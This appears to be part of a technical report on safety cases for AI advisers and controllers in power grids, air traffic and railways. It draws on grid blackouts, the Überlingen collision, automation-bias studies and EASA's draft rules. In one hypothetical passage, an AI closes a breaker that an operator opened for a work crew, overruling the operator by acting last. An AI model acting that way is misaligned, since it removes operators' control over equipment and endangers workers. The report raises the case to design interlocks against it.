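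### EASA's levels, from 0 to 3

EASA grades AI into levels by how the AI and the human divide the work. The last two columns of the table apply these levels to the safety case.

| Level | What the AI does | Burden on the human | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | None during operation | Nobody bases decisions on the output |
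| 1: augmentation and assistance | Helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide | Judge each piece of advice, then act | All five claims, for every proposal that could cause harm |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Notice a mistake unprompted and intervene | All five claims, and that the operator stays attentive |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Set limits beforehand and review results afterwards | The system is safe without live supervision |

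The burden on the operator changes most between levels 1 and 2. At level 1, an operator who looks away only causes a delay, because nothing happens until a human acts. At level 2, the AI acts without waiting, so an inattentive operator can let its mistakes through. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) calls level 2 "human-AI teaming", though the human may have nothing to do for hours. Under management by consent, the AI waits for approval, which keeps the safer default of level 1.

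At level 3 the human may be elsewhere or absent, as EASA (2026) explained when it published draft guidance for that level in June. The safety case must then rely entirely on the guard and the other protections. At every level, EASA considers placing a human "in the loop" insufficient by itself, and advises regulators to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

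### A grid overload: eight and a half minutes

*Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (ICS Investigation Expert Panel, 2025) provides real timings for a time budget from an overload, although AI played no reported part in it. A conductor on a 400-kilovolt line broke. The control room's N-1 check had predicted that losing this line would load one 220-kilovolt line to 98.2 per cent of its limit. But power stations in the area also lost output, and the load rose to 142.9 per cent.

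| Time | Event | Since the first fault |
|---|---|---|
| 11:51:08 | The 400-kilovolt line trips | 0 s |
| 11:52 | The 220-kilovolt line reaches 126 per cent of its limit | about 52 s |
| 11:52:45 | A large generating unit loses the last of its output | 97 s |
| 11:58:25 | A dispatcher asks the power company about that unit | 437 s |
| 11:59:44 | A dispatcher opens the overloaded line to save it from permanent damage | 516 s |
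| 11:59:47 | A relay opens one of the two remaining connections, and the other follows | 519 s |

The region was now an electrical island that lacked about 1,800 MW, and it collapsed in less than a second. The country lost 28 per cent of its consumption.

Suppose a learned adviser had proposed a switching plan for the operator to approve. It needs 60 seconds to calculate the plan, and the guard needs 40 to check it. The operator spends 120 seconds comparing the plan with other data and 120 on a separate simulation, and the switching takes 60. The total is 400 seconds. Advice from before 11:52:45 would have assumed generation that was about to disappear, so the adviser has to start then:

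516 − 97 − 400 = 19 seconds to spare

A good plan may not even have existed. The dispatchers looked for a switching remedy and found none, and they judged that changing the output of power stations would take too long.

The dispatchers also lacked information. They could not tell which plants on local networks had lost output, because some of those plants sent no live data to the control room. The large unit's breaker stayed closed although the unit produced nothing. An adviser connected to the same control system would have lacked the same information. The operator could add information by telephone, but the call about the large unit came only 79 seconds before the dispatcher opened the line.

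An operator would have had little reason to refuse an AI's proposal to open the line, since a human dispatcher chose the same step. A simulation might have shown that the remaining connections would fail, but the operator would still have needed another remedy.

In *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, attributes the growing overload to the unexpected loss of generation. In *Závěrečná zpráva* (2026), a working group of the Czech energy regulator, ERÚ, calls for checks that cover both the transition after a fault and the state that follows it. It also calls for faster information and more training for dispatchers in using their communication tools in real situations. These measures would also help an operator supervise an AI.

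### An air traffic conflict: under five minutes

The two crossing aircraft described earlier breach the five-mile minimum after 293 seconds and come within 2.8 nautical miles of each other after 315 seconds. The AI proposes that aircraft B turn 30 degrees left and pass behind aircraft A. By the same geometry, the turn must take effect within 269 seconds. The durations below are assumptions, which a real company would replace with measurements from its simulator.

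| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The AI detects the conflict and proposes the turn | 10 |
| The controller notices the proposal | 20 |
| The controller checks it against other traffic | 30 |
| The controller gives the instruction and the pilot repeats it | 15 |
| The pilot turns and the aircraft settles on its new heading | 30 |
| Total | 105 |

The controller has 164 seconds to spare, so human approval works here. If the AI misses the conflict and the first warning is the ground alert, two minutes before the breach, only 96 seconds remain for the turn. The same procedure would then finish nine seconds too late, so the controller would need a sharper turn or a change of height.

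Several proposals at once also use up the margin. Each takes 65 seconds of the controller's own time. If four equally urgent ones arrive together, the last turn takes effect after:

10 + 4 × 65 + 30 = 300 seconds

This is 31 seconds too late, so a company that relies on approval has to limit how many urgent proposals one controller can receive at once.

### The Iberian blackout: 24 seconds

On 28 April 2025, a rapid rise in voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Grids control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Shunt reactors are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. In Spain, operators connected and disconnected them by hand.

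Minutes before 12:32 on 28 April 2025, oscillations in the Spanish grid pulled the voltage down, and operators disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage. They also damped the oscillations, but the measures they used raised the voltage. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The first large group of generators disconnected at 12:32:57. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

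Nobody can read a proposal, check it and approve it in those 24 seconds while following the alarms. Operators could have gained time only by acting earlier, but the warning signs were weak. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts by 12:32, within the normal European range. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied.

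The investigators of the Iberian blackout recommend automatic control of shunt reactors. Human approval would have been too slow even if every operator had acted faultlessly. The investigators' simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they found many interacting causes, so faster reactors alone might not have been enough. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, insists it "did not fail".

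Automatic control does not require AI. A conventional relay could connect a reactor when the voltage passes a written threshold, and people could examine that rule for months beforehand. If a company gives the task to a learned controller, that controller works at EASA's level 3 during such an event, even if operators supervise it for the rest of the day.

### How people use a machine's advice

An operator with plenty of time may still approve a bad proposal because of automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's output. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events that needed a response. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.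 Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted gauges they knew to be reliable.

Automation can make even experienced operators worse at detecting the problems it misses. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a conflict detection aid. While the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

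Operators also reject good advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *Strategic Conformance* (2016), showed 16 air traffic controllers solutions that seemed to come from a machine. Some were disguised replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and others came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. Operators may therefore resist a machine-learning system that proposes a better but unfamiliar plan, and may approve their own mistakes when a system imitates them.

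Operators may keep responding to true alarms even when many alarms are false. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts at American control centres and found that nearly half were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false ones, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or answered them late. They often acted before the alert sounded. These controllers had their own radar picture and could judge the traffic for themselves, which an operator who sees the grid only through an AI's display cannot do.

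Explaining an AI's advice does not necessarily improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had online workers classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint result. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study of 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested designs that made participants think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least. They also take time, which a controller may not have.

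Mussi and colleagues likewise doubt simple explanations, because users must take them on trust. They would let operators explore the options and learn where the AI goes wrong. They also warn that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring, which people do badly.

None of these experiments used a modern learned adviser in a control room, and the trial of GridOptions with TenneT's operators contained no poor advice to catch. A company therefore has to measure how well its own operators recognise bad advice. It can mix dangerous proposals with ordinary ones in a simulator and count how many of the dangerous ones the operators reject. If they reject all 30 out of 30, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they miss at most about one in ten, the same bound as for an agent that passes 30 simulator exercises.

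The faulty proposals planted to test operators have to resemble the AI's real mistakes. They also have to be rare, because an operator who expects one every ten minutes will be more alert than one who has seen only good advice for months.

### Keeping the skill to take over

An operator who mostly approves plans gets less practice at making them. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA worried that AI would erode human skills, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Control-room work consists largely of mental tasks, and tests of older automation suggest that mental skills fade before manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, but they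 had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

In a more recent study of AI in medicine, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. A control room could guard against a similar loss of skill by having operators work regularly without the AI adviser and comparing their results from year to year.

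### Agents that had to warn a human

Operators could watch an AI less constantly if it warned them when it was about to fail. The *Learning to Run a Power Network* competition tested this idea in 2021. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how agents ran a simulated grid through 24 one-week scenarios while an artificial opponent disconnected lines about once a day. An agent could warn the operator that a failure was approaching and in which of three regions.

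A warning counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, since a person then has time for a proper study. The score for a valid warning was:

score = 100 × (1 − ((lead time − 35) ÷ 25)²) × F

*F* was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. The formula in the paper omits the square, but the reported scores fit only the squared version. A warning 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong region earned 43 points. A blackout without a valid warning carried a penalty of 200 points, and a week without a blackout earned 100. These scores made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

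The organisers gave the operator an attention budget to stop agents from warning all the time. Each warning used one unit. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day and could never exceed three.

The best agent got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. It gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and in the other three its best warning came only ten minutes ahead. The second-best agent gave a valid warning before four of eight failures. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine valid warnings named the right region. The best agent sent about 0.63 warnings a day, or roughly 80 over the period it survived, and no blackout followed most of them. Some of those may have been reasonable, because the agent may have solved the problem afterwards, but an operator would still have had to investigate them.

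A further experiment suggests that better agents may be harder to supervise. The organisers added a simple rule that raised a warning when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for an expert agent that tried to solve problems. With a simulated N-1 check added, the figures rose to 21 and 13. The expert agent had dealt with the obvious dangers, so its remaining failures had less obvious causes.

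The competition tested whether an agent could anticipate its own failure, but no human operators took part, and a number represented the person who would have to respond. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no paper by any of the winning teams, which limits what outsiders can learn about their methods. A natural next test would give the agents' warnings to real dispatchers and record how often the dispatchers prevent the blackout.

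### What people add

Operators can reject a plan that looks perfect in the data because they know things that nobody has entered into the system. A dispatcher may have heard, for example, that a protest is blocking the road to a substation or that a repair crew is running late. However, this safeguard is not reliable. On the Cambrian line, only the fourth driver reported the missing speed restriction.

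People can also improvise when a situation matches no plan. After the Czech collapse, dispatchers re-energised the region from the healthy part of the grid and gave priority to the substations that supply Prague. At 14:20 they stopped reconnecting customers, because the loss of one more element could have loaded the 220-kilovolt line to 180 per cent. They ordered a gas-fired power station to start, resumed reconnecting customers an hour later and had restored all supply by 17:35. The dispatchers had minutes or hours to think about these decisions. People made mistakes even with that much time, and in Spain several attempts to restart isolated areas failed.

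Beller and colleagues consider air traffic controllers a net benefit in unforeseen events, citing earlier work that found people better than machines at handling them. When a go-around conflicts with a departure, for example, the controller must immediately set priorities, instruct both crews and coordinate with neighbouring sectors. That judgement dates from 2022, and AI has improved greatly since. A company should test its operators and its AI on the same unfamiliar scenarios before deciding which to rely on.

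Approval by a named person also makes clear who answers for a decision, but holding that person responsible is fair only if they could have refused. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A controller who has nine seconds too few to check a proposal is in that position. If the time budget is too short for the controller to refuse, responsibility belongs to whoever authorised the automatic action, and the safety case should name them.

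## Operator priorities: which goal and whose command come first

Whoever authorises an AI to act must decide beforehand what it should do when two goals conflict. The cheapest way to relieve a congested power line may leave a higher risk of overload than a more expensive one. Mussi and colleagues point out that in air traffic, letting more aircraft into a sector raises capacity but strains the controller. Whoever authorises the AI must also decide which command takes priority when the AI, the operator and the protection equipment issue conflicting ones.

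### Three ways to rank goals

Suppose an adviser can reduce the load on a power line in two ways. Action A costs 10 units and leaves a 0.001 probability that the line will overload. Action B costs 40 units and leaves a 0.0001 probability.

A weighted sum turns the risk into a cost, and the adviser picks the action with the lowest score:

score = cost + weight × risk

With a hard limit, the adviser discards every action whose risk is above a stated value and picks the cheapest of the rest. With a strict (lexicographic) order, it compares actions on the most important goal and uses lower goals only to break ties.

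| Rule | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight 20,000 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 40 + 2 = 42 | A |
| Weighted sum, weight 50,000 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 40 + 5 = 45 | B |
| Hard limit of 0.0005 | Too risky | Permitted | B |
| Strict order, risk first | 0.001 | 0.0001 | B |

The weighted sum switches from A to B at a weight of 30 ÷ 0.0009, or about 33,333. An engineer could defend a weight of either 30,000 or 35,000, but the lower one selects A, which carries ten times the risk of B. The choice can also change while the weight stays the same. If electricity prices double, A costs 20 and B costs 80. At a weight of 50,000 the scores are then 70 and 85, and the adviser goes back to A.

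The limit on risk should therefore be set in the guard, where changing a weight or price cannot alter it, and the weights should affect only the choice among actions that the guard permits. The guard also needs its own conventional estimate of the risk, because it would permit A if it relied on a learned model that underestimated A's risk by more than half.

The limit must follow from the rate of overloads that the company tolerates over a year, because small risks add up. If the adviser faces such a choice 100 times a year and always takes a risk equal to the limit of 0.0005, the company should expect one overload every 20 years. On a stormy day, every available action may exceed the limit, so the adviser needs a written fallback, such as alerting the operator and proposing the least risky action.

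Now add action C, which costs 30 and leaves a risk of 0.00045. No weight will ever select it, because either A or B always has a lower score. The hard limit selects C as the cheapest permitted action. But the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable may still require B, which costs only 10 more. If an overload does damage worth 100,000 units, B's lower risk is worth:

(0.00045 − 0.0001) × 100,000 = 35 units

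Under a strict order, the system would choose B, but it would also choose an action that cost 4,000 and reduced the risk from 0.0001 to 0.00009. A sensible design for the grid therefore applies a fixed limit first and a weighted sum below it, with a weight high enough to satisfy the duty.

A strict order works well where the top goal is a requirement that many actions meet equally. Swissgrid says its autopilot for control energy works out how much energy the grid needs and always activates the most economical offers. Price affects who supplies the energy but not how much the grid gets. The safety case would still have to show that activating the cheapest offer cannot overload a line between the power station and the place where the grid needs the energy.

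### When supervisors change the priorities

Mussi and colleagues describe how supervisors can still change the priorities among trains, the delay thresholds and the re-scheduling algorithm when an AI re-schedules trains on its own. Each change alters the system that the safety case covers. For example, a test that gave express trains priority and used a three-minute delay threshold is not evidence about a network where freight has priority and the threshold is ten minutes.

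Claims that rest on the interlocking survive such a change, because it blocks conflicting routes whatever priority a train has. Claims that rest on measured behaviour may not. Suppose freight trains normally approach 40 red signals a day on some line, and a supervisor moves them to the bottom of the ranking. They now wait for every other train and approach 100. If drivers pass a red signal by mistake once in 100,000 approaches:

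40 × 365 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.15 red signals passed a year

100 × 365 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.37 red signals passed a year

Train protection and the overlap beyond the signal should still prevent a collision, but they are needed two and a half times as often because of a setting that seems to affect only punctuality.

The case therefore has to cover the whole range of settings that the company permits, and this range grows quickly. With four classes of train in any order, 15 possible delay thresholds and three algorithms, the number is:

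24 × 15 × 3 = 1,080 combinations

If each day takes a minute to simulate, simulating 1,000 days of traffic for each would take 100 computers more than a week. That is feasible, but the company would have to repeat it for every new version of the software. Testing only extreme thresholds is not enough. A very low one may cause constant changes of plan and a very high one may let queues build up, but a value in between could also combine badly with a particular ranking of trains.

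It would be easier to offer four tested profiles, such as "normal", "snow", "major event" and "line closed", and have the software reject anything else. The safety case would list the profiles as part of the operational design domain. Switching between profiles needs its own tests, because the AI may reverse decisions that drivers are already carrying out. The screen should also show which profile is active, because a supervisor coming on duty may not know that a colleague changed it during the previous shift.

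Adjustable priorities are harder to provide for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because training builds one weighting of the goals into its behaviour. Developers can retrain the agent for each priority profile and treat each retrained version as a separate component. Or they can train a single agent that takes the priorities as an input, but then a ranking that was rare in training is a form of distribution shift.

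### GridOptions: several plans in place of one

A company can also leave the final trade-off to the operator. TenneT's GridOptions shows several switching plans for the next day and how each performs on five objectives:

- the load on the lines with all equipment in service
- the load after the loss of any one element
- the number of times in the day when the arrangement changes
- the number of open busbar couplers, the switches that join two sections of a substation
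- the amount of switching between one arrangement and the next

Viebahn and colleagues describe how the tool uses all three encodings to find these plans. It first applies hard limits, allowing no more than three open couplers and considering only arrangements whose line loads are within the security limits. It then applies a strict order of priority, preferring arrangements that stay usable for the longest part of the day and breaking ties by line load or the number of open couplers. Finally, it draws many random sets of weights and calculates the best few plans for each set. No single set of weights determines the result, so the operator loses at most one option if a weight is badly chosen.

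The tool selects 20 to 30 of these plans that differ in the substations they use and in their strengths. The grid company's regular simulator then recalculates the flows more exactly. The operator sees a table with the highest load in each hour, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning thresholds. Operators prefer to keep all couplers closed if they can, so the table includes a plan that does this for comparison.

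In the first deployment, TenneT's tool checks a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast instead of running a full search. The full search took too long, and unfamiliar plans every day would have overloaded the operators, who have to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. TenneT revises the list about once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. The search applied its security limits to past days, so a plan from the list may exceed them today. In one published example, the alternative plan still left an overload at one point in the day. Because the tool only shows such a breach as a colour on the screen, the safety case has to rely on the operator to respect the limit, unless a separate guard rejects the plan.

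Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that giving people evidence for and against several options makes better use of their expertise than giving them advice they can only accept or reject, and that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The trial of GridOptions by Viebahn and colleagues did not test this claim. Its eight operators averaged 90 out of 100 on 11 small tasks, and their trust in AI tools scored 69. Workload and usability scores were almost perfect, but only three operators gave them, and two of the three had been chosen for their excellent results in the tasks.

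The trial did not measure the quality of the plans operators preferred, or whether two operators would prefer the same plan. Both matter more to a safety case than usability does. If one dispatcher accepts a load of 99 per cent to avoid switching and another switches at 90 per cent, the level of risk depends on who is on duty. TenneT could easily check whether operators agree by giving all eight the same 20 days and comparing their choices.

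An operator also cannot weigh a goal that is missing from the table. Viebahn and colleagues list voltage, phase angles and dynamic security as possible additions. Phase angles help show whether a coupler can be switched when the plan calls for it. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), which builds on TenneT's practice, acknowledges that its four objectives also leave out some aspects of grid performance.

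That study calculated every Pareto-optimal plan for one day, meaning every plan that could not be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Such a set would include options like action C, which cannot be found by weighting the goals alone. That day, the grid could avoid overloads after the loss of one element only by staying out of its normal arrangement for long periods. Operators could not both keep the normal arrangement they preferred and meet the security limit, so somebody had to decide which came first. Because the study covered only one day, it provides little evidence of how often this conflict occurs.

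Choosing among several plans takes time, so it suits the evening before, when TenneT's operators can wait an hour for a result. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, 2025) reports a reinforcement-learning method that produced day-ahead plans from TenneT's historical data in four to seven minutes, but the operator still has to compare them. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at TenneT, found that operators who have to react to sudden congestion have less time to optimise and accept worse outcomes. For decisions that must be made within minutes, the company has to rank the goals in advance.

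### Whose command comes first

The usual order of command is automatic protection, then the operator, then the AI. Protection comes first because it acts when the other layers have failed and there is no time for discussion. The operator ranks above the AI because the operator may know things that are not in the data and is accountable for the result.

This order of priority has to be built into the equipment as well as written in the manual. Suppose an operator opens a breaker so that a crew can work on the line. Five minutes later, the AI calculates that closing the breaker would reduce the load on a transformer, and sends the command. Earthing and physical locks should still protect the crew, but the AI has overruled the operator by acting last. An operator's command should therefore lock the breaker against the AI until the operator releases it.

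Human operators also need an order of authority. According to Mussi and colleagues, power grid operating rules designate a lead operator beforehand, for example by region or by escalation to management. Two AI advisers in neighbouring regions need the same kind of rule.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A mid-air collision over southern Germany shows what can happen when not everyone follows the same order of priority. A Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing freighter carrying two were converging at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling both, as well as a third aircraft from a second workstation, while his colleague rested. The visual conflict alert and the main telephone system were out of service for maintenance. The times come from the German accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and from the American aviation authority, in FAA's *Tupolev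 TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | 43 s |
| 21:34:56 | The cockpit alerts (ACAS) instruct the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | 36 s |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev | 29 s |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear it | 13 s |
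| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's ACAS calls for a faster climb | 8 s |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | 0 s |

The Boeing's crew followed the alert and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Before the collision, a copilot in the Tupolev, who had no assigned duties on that flight, twice pointed out that the alert called for a climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

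The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but it could still have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the aircraft collided, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed their alerts, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. Giving priority to either the controller or the alerts would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had applied the same rule.

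The crews had learned opposite priorities. The Boeing operator's manual clearly put the alert first. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool, although another passage prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an alert. International guidance had not reached every manual. A letter from ICAO (2002) quotes training objectives from 1997, which state that pilots should follow the alert when they receive conflicting instructions. BFU blamed the collision partly on rules that were incomplete and in places contradictory.

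There had also been a warning in January 2001, when a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend towards a DC-10. The 747's alert called for a climb, but its crew kept descending, while the DC-10 descended in response to its own alert. The crews saw each other and avoided a collision at the last moment. Nine people on the 747 suffered serious injuries.

### What the rule now covers

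This order of priority is now law. The British version, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an alert immediately, even if the controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an alert, the controller may not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", and is not responsible for separating that aircraft in the meantime. The rule also sets out when that responsibility resumes.

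Pilots have good reasons to follow the alert over the controller. The two aircraft coordinate their alerts so that one climbs when the other descends, while a controller may not know an alert has sounded. FlightGlobal adds that the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

A company that lets an AI instruct aircraft needs the same provisions for it. The AI must stop instructing an aircraft as soon as an alert sounds, and it needs a rule for when it may resume. It should not wait for the pilot's report, which at Überlingen came 23 seconds after the alert. Transponders can automatically send details of an alert to the ground, and the AI could use that message.

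People do not always follow a clear rule. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar data to examine 1,176 alerts in the busiest part of European airspace. Pilots followed only 38 per cent of them and ignored or flew against 58 per cent, according to the same researchers' summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent.

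The study assessed the aircraft's movement after eight seconds, so a correct response could narrowly fail, because a pilot may take five seconds to react and an aircraft in level flight then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. Results after 12 seconds were markedly better, but pilots still flew almost a third of the alerts incorrectly. The study did not examine why. A safety case therefore cannot assume that people will obey the top-ranked command just because a rule requires it. Airbus offers one remedy, an autopilot and flight director function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre. The equivalent in a control room is a guard that acts directly on the equipment instead of relying on the operator to act.

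### May an operator override the guard?

The main argument for an override is that the guard can be wrong. It may be relying on an incorrectly recorded breaker position, or the network may be outside the conditions the guard was designed for. Aviation law leaves room for human judgement in such cases. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* states that nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action will best avert a collision. It would also be unfair to hold operators responsible for a network while denying them the means to act.

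However, people are often wrong when they feel sure. EASA warns that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an alert because of what they can see outside. According to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. An override can also endanger someone who follows the order of command. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew followed their alert, but this did not protect them because the other crew did not follow theirs.

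Even careful operators will let some dangerous plans through. Suppose a guard blocks 100 switching plans a year, of which 90 are dangerous and 10 are safe. Operators correctly override 8 of the 10 safe ones, and wrongly override only 3 per cent of the dangerous ones:

90 × 0.03 = 2.7 dangerous plans a year

2.7 ÷ (8 + 2.7) ≈ 0.25

Although the operators judged 97 per cent of the dangerous plans correctly, a quarter of all overrides would be dangerous. The company gains eight useful plans in return. That is not worth the risk if a blocked plan costs only money, but it may be if a blocked plan means cutting off a hospital.

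Whether an operator may override a safety guard should depend on the time available and the information the operator has. Operators should not override a relay or an interlocking from the AI's screen, because these act within seconds or protect people who cannot see the decision. Railways already have a separate procedure for failed signals. An operator should be able to override a check on tomorrow's switching plan, because there is time to telephone a substation, confirm that a breaker is open and ask a colleague to approve the override. The override should apply only to that plan and expire with it. Operators should always be free to be more cautious than the guard, for example by ordering the backup controller to take over early.

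Companies can foresee many situations in which operators would want to override the guard. After a blackout, for example, a guard that enforced the N-1 rule would block almost every step of the restoration. Writing and testing a restoration mode with its own limits is safer than leaving tired people to override the guard 50 times in one night. If an operator overrides the guard in a situation that nobody foresaw, the override should cover only the operator's own commands. The guard must keep checking everything the AI proposes, because the operator's reason for distrusting the guard doesn't make the AI more trustworthy.

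## Approval, monitoring and re-approval after a change

If operators override the guard more often each month, the safety case may be going out of date. The network may have changed since the company tested the learned component, or a retrained version may behave differently from the one the assessor examined. The company therefore has to keep checking whether the claims in the safety case still hold, and it needs a procedure for approving each new version.

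In late 2026, most binding rules for network companies applied to any change of equipment, whether or not it involved AI. The documents written for AI were mostly drafts, voluntary guidance or laws whose duties had not yet taken effect. Technical standards bind a company only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires them.

### Aviation: assurance of the learning process

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will fit the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list Regulation (EU) 2017/373, on air traffic services, among the laws affected. That regulation already requires air traffic companies to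 assess the safety of each change to their systems, notify the authority, and state what they will measure to show that the service stays safe.

EASA's approach centres on learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process until the component meets its requirements and copes with new inputs and small disturbances. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give one reason why older methods fall short. Software testers measure how much of the code their tests have run. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage and prove almost nothing.

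The evidence falls into four groups:

- Data: where the data came from, whether the labels are right, and whether the data covers the operational design domain.
- Training: a record of how the developers produced each version, so that engineers can trace a fault back to the data or the settings.
- Model: tests on independent data for accuracy, robustness and performance on new inputs.
- Implementation: proof that the model on the operational computer behaves like the one the developers trained.

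Coverage of the domain is hard to show. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one method EASA suggests is to divide the range of every input into intervals and examine each combination. A sector-planning tool with eight inputs and ten intervals for each would have 10⁸ combinations. Even ten million training examples, all in different combinations, would leave 90 per cent of them empty. Many of the empty combinations may be impossible in practice, but someone has to show which ones are.

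EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how the model will perform on new inputs. A simple one is:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2n))

Here *n* is the number of independent test cases and *δ* the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 cases, a measured error rate of 1 per cent and a *δ* of 0.05, the true rate is at most about 2.2 per cent. The bound holds only while new cases come from the same mix of situations as the test cases, so it no longer applies once the traffic changes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) adds that statistical tests alone cannot meet EASA's objectives.

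### Where reinforcement learning stands

NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn in service, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*.

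The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, addresses reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains that Issue 03 extends learning assurance to the scenarios used in training, which must be correct, complete and representative, as labelled data must be. The concept paper is not law. In late 2026, an air traffic company with a reinforcement-learning agent therefore had draft guidance to work from but no proposed rule, and would have had to agree the requirements with its authority case by case.

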